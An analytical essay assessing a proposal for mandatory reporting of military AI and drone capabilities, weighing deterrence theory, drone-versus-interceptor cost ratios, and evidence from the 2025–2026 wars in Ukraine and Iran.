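# Mandatory Reporting of Military AI and Drone Capabilities as a Means to Strategic Stability

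## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Mandatory reporting of military AI and drone capabilities is a proposal to make states regularly inform each other, or an international body, about the artificial intelligence and drones in their armed forces. Drones are uncrewed vehicles that scout and strike in the air, on land and at sea. The aim is strategic stability, which roughly means that rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race each other in arms. States have long exchanged data about tanks and nuclear missiles in the belief that rivals who know more about each other are less likely to go to war by mistake. The proposal would extend that practice to armed drones that cost less than a family car and to software that picks targets.

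Events in 2026 made the subject more urgent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that only weeks into the Iran war, some commentators were already calling it the first AI war. Others concluded that a weak state can make war more damaging for a strong one by attacking economic targets with cheap drones and missiles. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in April the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than a hundred experts to Pacific Grove, California, to begin work on "anticipatory arms control" for AI. That meeting dealt with nuclear and biological dangers, whereas the proposal examined here starts with cheap weapons.

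### The October 2025 brief

*Offense Without Limits* is a policy brief by Shamir Hyman and Andreas Olsson, both engineers, and Ira Straus, an Atlantic Council analyst. The Center for War/Peace Studies, a New York nonprofit that Richard Hudson founded in 1977, posted it on its blog on 23 October 2025. According to On Think Tanks, the centre's main aim is an international political and legal system that would help abolish war.

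*Mandatory Reporting of Military AI and Drone Capabilities as a Means to Strategic Stability* begins with the nuclear age, when fear kept the peace. The major powers had forces that could survive an attack and hit back, so an aggressor stood to lose more than it could gain. The paper argues that drones and AI are eroding this deterrence. In its account, a $20,000 drone can destroy a $2 million defence system, and adding drones to a swarm increases an attacker's strength exponentially, while a defender's grows only linearly. A victim who cannot tell who sent the drones also does not know whom to punish. The paper calls the result "strategic cost collapse" and expects a "hot peace" of continuous, low-cost aggression below the threshold of declared war. It describes the change as a move from "deterrence through fear to instability through asymmetry". This condition, in which cheap attack outpaces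 costly defence and the threat of retaliation no longer restrains attackers, can be called asymmetric instability.

The brief is less about drones than about artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task, which the authors expect to take control of the world's means of violence and become its government. The reporting proposal takes up five sentences and fewer than sixty words near the end of a list of recommendations that also includes brain implants and a standing commission on machine governance. The authors ask for mandated "transparency in AI and drone capability reporting", an Offense–Defense Cost Index that would continuously compare how attack and defence perform around the world, and a registry of highly autonomous systems, training resources and computing capacity. They model the registry on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks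 whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. The only benefit they claim for the proposal is "technical support for near-term prospects of stability".

The proposal leaves nearly everything open, including who would report, to whom, how often, under what law and with what penalty for failing to do so. It also does not define high autonomy. The three instruments need different data. A cost index needs prices and combat results, a registry of computing capacity needs an inventory of data centres, and neither would necessarily record how many attack drones a state has near a border. The memo acknowledges that it is incomplete. Its last recommendation is to take quick, imperfect steps, and it describes itself as "unperfected" on the same principle.

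The centre has not filled in the gaps since. Hyman and Straus (2025) drafted a platform for its AI work that December, *Four Pillars of AI Policy*, and the Center for War/Peace Studies' *Four Pillars for Research on AGI* (2026) followed in January. Both call for faster AI research and for regulation that channels AI without slowing it. A duty to report would be consistent with that position, since it forbids nothing, but neither document mentions the duty, the index or the registry. Anyone assessing the proposal has to build most of it from older work on deterrence and arms control.

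### Deterrence and stability

The Center on Law and Security (2015) defines deterrence as influencing an adversary's calculation of costs and benefits so that he refrains from something. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) gives a Cold War example in which the U.S. Secretary of State publicly declares that America would go to war over its position in Berlin, and hopes that Moscow believes it. This is deterrence by punishment. A state can also deter by denial, which means persuading the attacker that the attack will fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to fitting a car with an anti-theft device so that thieves try another one. The brief's complaint about drones applies to both kinds of deterrence. If intercepting a drone costs a hundred times as much as the drone itself, denial becomes unaffordable, and if nobody can identify the sender, the defender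 doesn't know whom to punish.

Deterrence by punishment works only if the means of punishing survive the first attack. A second-strike capability is the ability to hit back after a well-executed surprise attack, and *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) showed how far this differs from owning weapons. A commentator of the day had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in heavy shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Survival was also only one of six requirements. The force had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated.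 From a report that gave only the number of bombers, a reader would have learned almost nothing about whether they deterred anyone.

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once relations have broken down. The theory comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described how fear of a surprise attack can itself push a state to launch one. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) collects cases in which such fear changed how states handled their nuclear forces. On 18 October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Arms-race stability is the absence of a similar pressure to build more weapons. Acton's example is Nikita Khrushchev, who was content with a modest long-range force until he learned in early 1962 that the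 Americans had studied a first-strike plan the previous summer. Worry about whether his missiles would survive then seems to have helped drive a major Soviet build-up. Acton regards both kinds of instability as the same fear, acting over hours in a crisis and over years in a weapons programme.

Strategic stability usually means crisis stability and arms race stability together. Acton reports three senses that Edward Warner, an American arms negotiator, found in use: this narrow one, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and a generally peaceful international order. American officials mostly keep to the narrow sense. Russian officials have extended it to imbalances in conventional forces, and many Chinese writers doubt that it applies at all between unequal powers. Governments could therefore sign a reporting agreement to promote strategic stability but expect it to disclose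 different facts.

Most definitions of strategic stability also tie it to nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), for example, describes rivals with no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Drones mostly carry conventional explosives, so the proposal needs a broader definition. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) provides one, in which rivals perceive a balance of capabilities and intentions such that nobody needs to start or escalate a war except by deliberate choice. Under this definition, a war started by a state that wants it and has judged its chances correctly is not a failure of stability, and reporting would not prevent it.

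States do not always want stability. Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling, while arguing for a stable balance, sent President Kennedy a memo on the 1961 Berlin crisis that recommended using nuclear weapons to raise the risk for the Soviets. A government that hopes to gain from its rival's uncertainty has a reason to preserve that uncertainty.

### Transparency, declaration, verification and limits

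Transparency, reporting, verification and arms control are separate things, though the brief asks for the first two together and much writing on the subject blurs all four. Transparency means that information about a state's forces is available to other states, however it gets out. A declaration is a state's own formal statement of its forces or activities. Verification is checking a declaration or a commitment against evidence that the declaring state does not fully control. Arms limitation is an agreement to cap, reduce or give up certain weapons.

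Transparency, declarations, verification and limits are different things, as an imaginary example shows. A state keeps 4,000 one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets, in sheds near its border. Commercial satellites photograph the sheds and soldiers post videos of the launchers, so its neighbours have a fair idea of the force even though the defence ministry has said nothing. This is transparency without a declaration. If the ministry then reports 4,000 drones with a range of 1,000 kilometres but lets nobody into the sheds, it has made a declaration without verification, and the true figure might be 9,000. Suppose it then admits inspectors, who count 4,000. The following year it builds 20,000 more and declares them all, and the inspectors confirm the new total. Its neighbours are now in much greater danger, despite honest and verified reporting, because nothing limited the force.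 Limits can also exist without the rest. Two rivals could each promise to stay under 5,000 drones without exchanging figures or allowing inspections, but each would have to take the other's word.

The mandatory reporting described in the brief would produce declarations. Whether anyone could verify them depends on how closely the system is meant to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the brief does not specify. The brief proposes no limits on drones.

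This makes the proposal a confidence-building measure, a step such as a notification, data exchange or hotline that lowers the risk of unintended war without limiting forces. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, follows the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting these measures into four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, agreeing rules of the road for military operations, and restricting readiness and operations. The Soviet–American hotline of 1963 belongs to the first kind. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between the two navies, belongs mainly to the third. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes such measures as flexible tools that states shape around common interests. Arms limitation goes further, and states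 pursue it for more varied reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three: to dismantle arsenals and the interests behind them, to remove the weapons that reward striking first, or to lock in an advantage over a rival. A demand for reports can also serve the last purpose if one side has much more to hide.

### Binding, political and voluntary reports

Mandatory reporting removes that flexibility because a state owes the report under a treaty, a binding decision such as one by the UN Security Council, or national law. A state that fails to file breaks the law, whether or not other states can do anything about it. National law differs from the other two because a parliament can require its own defence ministry or drone makers to disclose, but cannot bind rival countries.

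A politically binding commitment is a public promise without legal force, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed, according to Horowitz. CNAS argues that states could use a code of conduct for military AI to signal intentions and coordinate behaviour without making it law. It also warns that states might hold back a capability because they trust the code, then find that a rival has cheated. Voluntary reporting involves no promise, so each government can choose whether to file. For example, the UN Register of Conventional Arms invites states to submit yearly returns.

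How binding a reporting duty is and how well anyone can check compliance are separate matters. A treaty may require reports that nobody has the right to verify, and a state may invite foreign observers to look at drones it never had to declare. The word "mandate" in the brief makes reporting binding in principle but leaves open how well it could be checked.

### What military AI and drones cover

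Military AI is harder to define than a class of missile because AI is a general-purpose technology, which CNAS likens to the computer or the internal combustion engine. What counts as AI also changes: Horowitz notes that people once thought a machine would need intelligence to win at chess, and called it mere programming once one did. A duty to report "AI" would therefore have to name uses, and three matter most here. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander. Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* describes such a system, in which an algorithm reads satellite images, matches communications with people's movements, classifies a possible target and recommends a strike within seconds. Command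 and control means the systems through which leaders learn what is happening and send orders, including early warning of missile attack. Automation in these systems is older than modern AI. By most accounts Horowitz cites, the Soviet Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff.

Drones are easier to see than military AI and nearly as varied. The word covers any uncrewed vehicle in the air, on land or at sea, whether remotely controlled or autonomous. Some are used only for surveillance. CNAS (2024) reported that by early 2024 Russia had so many Orlan-10 and ZALA surveillance drones that Ukrainian troops sometimes did not bother to shoot them down, knowing that replacements would come. Others are one-way attack weapons. At sea, Ukraine's Magura V5 and Sea Baby cost around $250,000 each, and an open-source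 weapons researcher told AI Frontiers, for *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, that sea drones had sunk or damaged as much as a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The category also includes Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater vehicle whose existence Horowitz treats as uncertain. A single count of drones that included all of these systems would mean little.

Military AI and drones overlap only in part. An autonomous attack drone falls into both categories, but a soldier can also fly an attack drone by hand with no AI aboard, and an AI decision-support system may direct crewed artillery from a server far from any weapon.

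### The argument in six premises

The brief's authors state a fear and a remedy and do not spell out how one leads to the other. For their recommendation to follow, six things have to hold:

1. **Deterrence is weakening.** Drones and military AI are making attack cheaper relative to defence and retaliation less certain.
2. **Better information reduces miscalculation.** Some decisions to fight or escalate rest on a wrong estimate of the other side's capabilities, intentions or likely response, and reports would correct enough of these errors to matter.
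3. **The relevant facts can be reported.** Whatever makes a force dangerous can go into a return, even when much of it is software.
4. **Reports can be checked.** Other states can find out whether a return is true, or at least catch the lies that matter most.
5. **Disclosure costs less security than it brings.** What a state gives away to a rival who may one day fight it weighs less than the mistakes it prevents.
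6. **States can be brought to report.** Some mixture of interest, pressure and law would get the countries that matter to file, and to go on filing.

Of these premises, that deterrence is weakening and that information prevents miscalculation are factual claims about how weapons and governments behave, and the wording of a treaty can't make them true. Whether the facts can be reported, whether anyone can check them and whether states will comply are design questions, because the answers depend on what the form covers, what access inspectors get and what a state loses by refusing. The fifth premise is partly factual and partly a question of design. How much a rival could exploit a given fact depends on military conditions, but the designer chooses which facts to ask for, how old they may be and who sees them.

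The brief argues only for the first of these ideas. It never mentions miscalculation, though CNAS comes closer to making that link when it suggests that governments may find it harder to judge their rivals' strength as military power moves into software. The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that states could report the relevant facts and that somebody could check them. The brief does not discuss the security risks of disclosure. It is, if anything, pessimistic about compliance, saying that governments are unlikely to quickly build a binding global mechanism for governing technology and that existing arms-control treaties cannot cope with AI and drone swarms.

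Some premises also matter more than others. If deterrence turned out to be working well, the proposal would be less urgent, but reports might still prevent an occasional mistake. If better information did nothing to reduce miscalculation, there would be no reason to collect the reports, however honest and complete. A failure in one design premise also tends to weaken others. A government that cannot check its rival's report will value it less, and so will find it harder to justify disclosing its own capabilities. If it thinks disclosure would do it too much harm, it will stay out unless somebody can make it join.

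## Whether drones and AI are weakening deterrence

The argument that deterrence is weakening combines an economic claim, that drones and AI have made attack far cheaper than defence, with a behavioural one, that threats of retaliation therefore restrain fewer attackers. The Center for War/Peace Studies infers the second claim from the first, arguing in its brief that nuclear deterrence rested on "cost symmetry" as well as on arsenals that could survive an attack, and that drones are now destroying that symmetry.

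The Cold War had no such symmetry. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts debated missile defence in terms of a cost-exchange ratio, meaning the amount a defender must spend to offset each additional dollar the attacker spends. According to a wiki article on doc.surf, the Americans would have needed dozens of Sprints, a short-range interceptor, for every warhead the Soviets added. Once engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile, the ratio moved so far in the attacker's favour that the debate ended. This helped persuade both governments to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. Attack was much cheaper than defence during decades that the brief describes as stable, and this probably contributed to the stability because neither side could buy protection from retaliation.

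Cheap weapons weaken deterrence if they can destroy the forces that would retaliate, if nobody can tell who sent them, or if they let an attacker win something the defender could previously have denied it. A low price does not weaken deterrence by itself.

### The offence–defence balance

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the offence–defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 billion on troops and minefields along a border, and an invader would need $3 billion to break through, the balance is 3 to 1, which favours defence. If a new weapon lets the invader break through for $800 million, the balance falls to 0.8 to 1, which favours attack.

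Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that the offense-defense balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They think the critics exaggerated, but some of the difficulties are real. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, apply the theory to Taiwan using four indicators: cost, territorial goals, optimality (roughly, whether each side makes the best use of what it has) and force employment. Only cost is a price, and price doesn't capture differences in skill, such as a good crew getting more out of the same radar than a poor one.

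Whether drones weaken deterrence also depends on geography. The small piloted drones that are vital at the Ukrainian front were no use to American forces in the Gulf, because they fly only about 20 miles. Rapid-fire guns protect a remote airfield well, but over a city their shells fall on people. The attacker's aim matters as much as geography. An army that wants to take a province has to defeat the force holding it, while a government that wants to frighten insurers and oil traders may need only a few hits a week.

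The word "territory" in the definition causes the most trouble for the brief, because long-range attack drones don't take any. On the ground, drones may well help the defender, and the brief concedes that front lines in Ukraine have hardened. Cogan and Panda conclude that drones could strengthen Taiwan by raising an invader's losses and complicating its supply lines, provided that Taiwan buys cheaply, keeps its factories running and changes its doctrine. Drones could therefore make conquest harder while making bombardment easier. Research has not caught up with this possibility. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, criticises scholars for mostly assuming, without testing, that new technologies favour attack, and for concentrating on land war when they study the balance.

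### What it costs to stop a hundred drones

For air attack, analysts usually divide the defender's cost of stopping a weapon by the attacker's cost of sending it. Unlike in Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, a high figure is bad for the defender.

An illustrative raid of 100 attack drones at $35,000 each would cost the attacker $3.5 million. *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives that price for LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136. OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) puts the Shahed itself at $20,000 to $50,000. If the defender stops each drone with a $3 million missile, it spends $300 million, or about $86 for each dollar the attacker spends. If it instead sends two $3,000 interceptor drones at each target, it spends $600,000, or about 17 cents per attacker dollar.

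The same calculation with other weapons gives widely varying results. The Patriot price comes from Small Wars Journal (2026), and the prices of the two air-to-air missiles come from CSIS. The interceptor drone's price is the midpoint of the $2,000 to $4,000 range in CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*.

| Used against each drone | Price per shot | Cost for 100 drones | Defender's dollars per attacker's dollar |
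|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | $390 million | 111 |
| One AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | $103 million | 29 |
| One AIM-9X air-to-air missile | $447,000 | $44.7 million | 13 |
| Two interceptor drones | $3,000 | $0.6 million | 0.17 |

The brief's figure of a $20,000 drone destroying a $2 million defence system compares the cost of the drone with the cost of what it destroys when it gets through. It doesn't account for how often drones get through.

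The table leaves it out as well, since it assumes that every drone is stopped. A fairer ratio adds the damage from the ones that are not. If the attacker pays *a* for a drone, and the defender fires *k* interceptors at it, each costing *c* and hitting with probability *p*, and a drone that gets through does damage worth *D* on average, then the defender's loss per attacker's dollar is:

$$R = \frac{kc + (1-p)^k D}{a}$$

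Ukrainian officials put the success rate of their interceptor drones above 60%. With *p* at 0.6 and two interceptors per target, 16 drones in 100 get through. If each does $1 million of damage, the ratio rises from 0.17 to 4.7, and the attacker is ahead again. With five of these cheap interceptors per target, only one drone in 100 gets through and the ratio falls to 0.72, which puts the defender ahead.

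Expensive missiles are still worth firing at drones that threaten valuable targets. If a $3 million missile has a 95% chance of stopping a drone, it is a better choice than a pair of interceptor drones when the average hit would cost more than about $27 million, as it could at a refinery or radar site. CSIS makes the same point about the million-dollar AIM-120: firing one is better than letting the drone through, but nobody can keep doing so for long.

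The formula also treats each interceptor's chances as independent, which overstates the defender's chances because two interceptors can fail for the same reason, such as fog or a lost data link. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes how trouble with one satellite network threatened the gains of the whole interceptor force.

The brief's claim that swarms give attackers exponential growth does not hold for cost, since 200 drones cost about twice as much as 100. But damage can rise sharply once a raid has more drones than the defences can engage. If a city's defences could engage 150 drones a night and stop nine in ten of those, ten drones would get through from a raid of 100, and 65 from a raid of 200: 15 that the defences missed and 50 that they never engaged. From a raid of 300, 165 would get through. Doubling the first raid multiplies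 the hits by six and a half, but beyond the defences' capacity each extra drone adds just one more hit. The defender can raise that capacity by buying more interceptors.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, simple models of ground invasion and cyberattack suggest that growing investment by both sides favours attack at low levels of investment and defence at high levels. Drones may not follow the same pattern. If they do, the attacker's present advantage is partly due to how little most countries had spent on stopping drones.

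### Ukraine, where the advantage keeps changing hands

The best-known sceptics wrote before any of these interceptors existed in quantity. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examines three conflicts that commentators had called drone revolutions: western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. The quality of air defences, electronic jamming and crews differed across these cases, and the paper found that drones did not succeed regardless of those differences. They were vulnerable to jamming and air defence, and depended on costly supporting equipment and trained people. The paper describes air war since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, and drones as one more step in that contest.

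Calcara and colleagues studied large reusable drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off and loiter at medium altitude. A Shahed weighs perhaps a third of that and is not expected to return. An attack with 100 Shaheds may succeed even if 90 are shot down, whereas losing nine of ten reconnaissance drones would be a disaster for an air force. The study therefore does not refute the brief on cheap one-way attack drones, but its idea of move and countermove describes the air war over Ukraine rather well.

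Ukraine first fired Patriot missiles at Shahed drones. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Middle East Eye that this was unsustainable in both cost and numbers. Ukraine turned to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard, a Cold War anti-aircraft gun, and mounted machine guns on transport planes. In February 2024, CNAS still judged electronic warfare the most effective way to stop drones. Ukraine then mass-produced interceptor drones. CSIS cites official claims that it made more than 100,000 in 2025 and that deliveries were near 950 a day that December.

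The system became established in the spring of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), which tracked weekly launches and interceptions, reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March. In one week of May, Russia launched 2,500 drones. Building that many Patriot missiles would take more than four years at the current rate of 600 a year, while building that many Ukrainian interceptors would take less than three days at the December rate. Russian launches then fell noticeably.

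Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted dropped. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reports that the kill rate against jet drones had reached 55% by late September. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, cites Ukraine's General Staff for a rate of 77% in one week of late November, compared with 91% for other drones. All of these rates come from a government at war that has an interest in looking competent, but a government that only wanted to look good would probably not have published a rate as low as 55%.

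Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* that stopping a jet drone costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon used to stop it. The charity she covers thinks these drones now behave like small cruise missiles. They presumably also cost more than propeller drones, so Ukraine's success has pushed Russia towards more expensive weapons. President Zelenskyy, citing internal Russian documents, says Moscow plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. A campaign on that scale is expensive even if each drone is relatively cheap.

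Ukraine's worst gap in air defense is against ballistic missiles, which are much older and far more expensive weapons than attack drones. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) explains that mobile gun crews and interceptor drones catch most slow drones, while ballistic missiles still get through because Ukraine lacks the means to stop them.

### The Iran war and the interceptors that ran short

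The Iran war tested defenders who had not spent years preparing. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated mainly against the Gulf Arab states. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, and found that drones made up about 71% of recorded strikes in the first week. The United Arab Emirates, which was attacked most, had intercepted 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles by the April ceasefire, according to The National's *Live updates* (2026).

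Air defences intercepted most of the drones. Emirati figures published on 4 March show 876 interceptions out of 941 drones detected, or 93% (Military Times, 2026). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives reported interception rates of 80 to 90% for some Gulf states but notes that the United States had not verified them.

The cost of this success is disputed. CSIS found that the defenders mostly used helicopters, jets and short-range ground weapons against Shaheds. Early coverage described them using Patriots and even THAAD, a system for intercepting ballistic missiles at high altitude, but CSIS found that American forces almost never did so, though Gulf states may have in the first days. An estimate in Military Times fits that account. It found that Gulf states spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones, or $700,000 to $980,000 per $35,000 drone. That is roughly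 the price of one air-to-air missile and far below the price of a Patriot. The defenders paid too much, but the ratio of 86 to 1 in the worked example is close to a worst case.

Patriot interceptors still ran short, mainly because of ballistic missiles. According to estimates in Small Wars Journal, the United States used 1,060 to 1,430 of its 2,330 interceptors in 39 days of fighting, and replacements take about three and a half years to deliver. Fox News reported estimates from JINSA, a Washington think tank, that Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its stock and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75%. In late July, after a June ceasefire had collapsed, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that CSIS analysts put the remaining American stock at 759 to 827. The shortage also affected countries outside the war. Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026)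 reports that some European governments kept missiles that Ukraine urgently wanted.

Drones add to this shortage even when defenders don't fire Patriots at them. CNAS described Russia using drones to use up Ukrainian interceptors and locate air defences before firing costlier missiles. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that Iran mixed drones with advanced ballistic missiles in July, but its title overstates the evidence. In the same month, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found that interception rates were still high and American operations undiminished, despite extensive damage to bases.

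That damage shows why a high interception rate can mislead. In *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, Scanlon (2026) reports hits on radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at bases in five countries. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, so losing one matters far more than the average hit. Crowded skies also led Kuwaiti air defences to mistake three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shoot them down. A comparison of drone and interceptor prices would not include that loss.

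The most effective defence against Iran's drones and missiles may have been to attack them before launch. Iran fired over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but a week into the war its drone launches had fallen by 83% and its missile launches by 90%. By then American and Israeli aircraft were bombing its launchers, stocks and factories, though CSIS notes that Iran may also have been rationing what was left. Few countries could do the same. If destroying drones before launch is the best way to stop a mass attack, a government that expects one has a reason to strike first, which makes crises less stable.

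### The Offense–Defense Cost Index

Compilers of the brief's Offense–Defense Cost Index would need worldwide data on the price of each attacking and defending weapon, the number of attacking weapons launched, the shots fired at each, the number that got through and the damage they did. They would also need data on weapon stocks and monthly output, because price alone does not show how long a defence can last.

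At the rate Patriot missiles were used during the first 39 days, a stock of about 800 would last three to four weeks, and a month of current production would last less than two days. ORF Middle East calls production time a third asymmetry, alongside cost and the difficulty of detecting low, slow drones. A rich state can tolerate a bad price ratio for years, but it can still run out of missiles if it uses them faster than they are built.

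Governments at war control most of these data and can change what they publish. CSIS found that the Emirates reported both detections and interceptions until 9 March but only detections afterwards, so nobody could calculate their later interception rate. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only interceptions. It was also unclear whether any of the totals included drones that American forces had shot down.

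Even perfect data would not justify a single global interception rate. In the late November week over Ukraine, Vivdych counts 255 jet drones and about 70 others that the defenders did not stop. Together with the two interception rates, these counts imply that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jet drones and 780 others, and that the defenders stopped 83% of them overall. If Russia had sent only jet drones, the overall rate would have been 77% with no change in the quality of the defence. An average of Ukraine's rate and the Gulf's would not describe either war, and updating the index only once a year would hide the swings during 2026.

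Interception rates are also a flawed measure of air defense. Israel often lets weapons land in open country to save interceptors, according to Middle East Eye, and an index that counted these as failures would lower Israel's score for a sensible decision. Damage prevented is a better measure, but estimating it requires guessing what each drone would have hit.

A more useful index would be a set of tables showing, for each region and type of weapon, the shots needed per target, the share that gets through, the likely damage and how many weeks stocks would last. Even then, it would measure deterrence by denial and show very little about deterrence by punishment.

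### Drones against nuclear forces

The most serious concern is that cheap drones can destroy the weapons a state needs to retaliate. Ukraine came close to testing this on 1 June 2025. Its security service had smuggled small explosive drones into Russia, hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers parked near air bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and the drones attacked bombers standing in the open, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

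Some of these aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia no longer makes the types it lost, so quadcopters did lasting harm to part of its nuclear force. Russian doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for nuclear use. The attack might therefore have set off something worse, but Moscow responded with conventional strikes.

Russia could still retaliate against anyone, because most of its deployed long-range warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, which the operation did not hit. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare and depended on large, thin-skinned targets at known locations. An attacker hoping to escape nuclear retaliation would need to find and destroy nearly every weapon on every kind of platform at about the same time, not just ten bombers.

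AI might eventually help an attacker find mobile missiles and submarines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how drones could watch the trucks that carry mobile missiles while software combined their pictures with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could warn of passing submarines. He also explains why this may not work. The attacker must track every launcher at once across a large country that is trying to hide them, and knowing where a launcher is helps little if it moves before a weapon arrives. Underwater drones have limited power and cannot communicate easily, and even watching the known passages would take a vast number of sensors.

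Horowitz argues that the effect of AI depends mostly on how confident a state is in its second-strike forces. A confident state has little reason to give dangerous tasks to an unreliable machine, but one that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may automate its warning systems or send nuclear weapons to sea on uncrewed vessels. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to do this than the United States. This prediction is theoretical, and he says AI's use in nuclear forces is too new to test it.

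The bomber raid makes his argument more pressing for small nuclear powers. A state with a few aircraft and a handful of missile garrisons could lose much more from one such operation than Russia did. It might respond by moving its weapons out of their bases early in a crisis, and its rival might mistake this for preparation to attack. This could happen even if drones were unable to disarm the country, as long as its leaders thought they might.

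### Unknown attackers and fast machines

Attacks that are hard to attribute can also cause instability, whatever the weapon's price, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Recent wars offer limited support for the brief's view that attribution is becoming harder. Drones leave wreckage, and on 3 March the Emirati defence ministry displayed pieces of three Shahed models. Investigators used serial markings on other debris to trace one drone to a factory in Izhevsk, Russia, which suggests that Iran may have been using Russian-made copies of its own design.

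The Izhevsk drone also shows that wreckage can reveal who built a weapon without revealing who launched it. When Yemen's Houthi movement claimed an attack on Saudi Arabia in 2019, the argument was about allegedly Iranian missiles and how far Tehran was responsible. Launching drones from trucks inside the target country, as Ukraine did, means the launch site does not identify the attacker either. Ukraine claimed that operation at once, but another state might have kept quiet.

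Difficulty in identifying an attacker weakens deterrence less when there is time to investigate. A government can still punish the attacker weeks later, and an aggressor who expects that has reason for caution. In a crisis, leaders may feel that they have only hours to respond, and blaming the wrong country becomes a greater danger than leaving the attacker unpunished.

Speed is a separate problem, and would be one even if drones cost as much as fighter jets. Militaries want AI partly so that they can act faster than an opponent. Horowitz describes how the fear of losing a conventional war in days could push a nuclear state to launch on warning, before any enemy weapon has landed, or to give local commanders advance authority to fire. His best-known example of the danger of haste is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav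 Petrov, judged that it was malfunctioning. A future officer might trust an AI warning system, particularly if it had usually been right. That system would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, since there is no large set of real ones.

Horowitz expects this danger to change with experience. At first, people trust a new system more than it deserves, which is known as automation bias. After some accidents they trust it too little, and their expectations match its performance only later. He places the greatest risk in the first period, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has faults. Faster detection could also help by giving leaders more time to think. Whether AI speeds up or slows down a crisis therefore depends on how a government uses the time saved.

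### Where deterrence is weaker

Between the largest nuclear powers, the evidence does not support the brief's claim that drones undermine mutual assured destruction. After a drone attack on its bombers, Russia could still destroy any country that attacked it. Sensors and software that better track submarines and mobile missiles could change this, but they would endanger those weapons even without armed drones.

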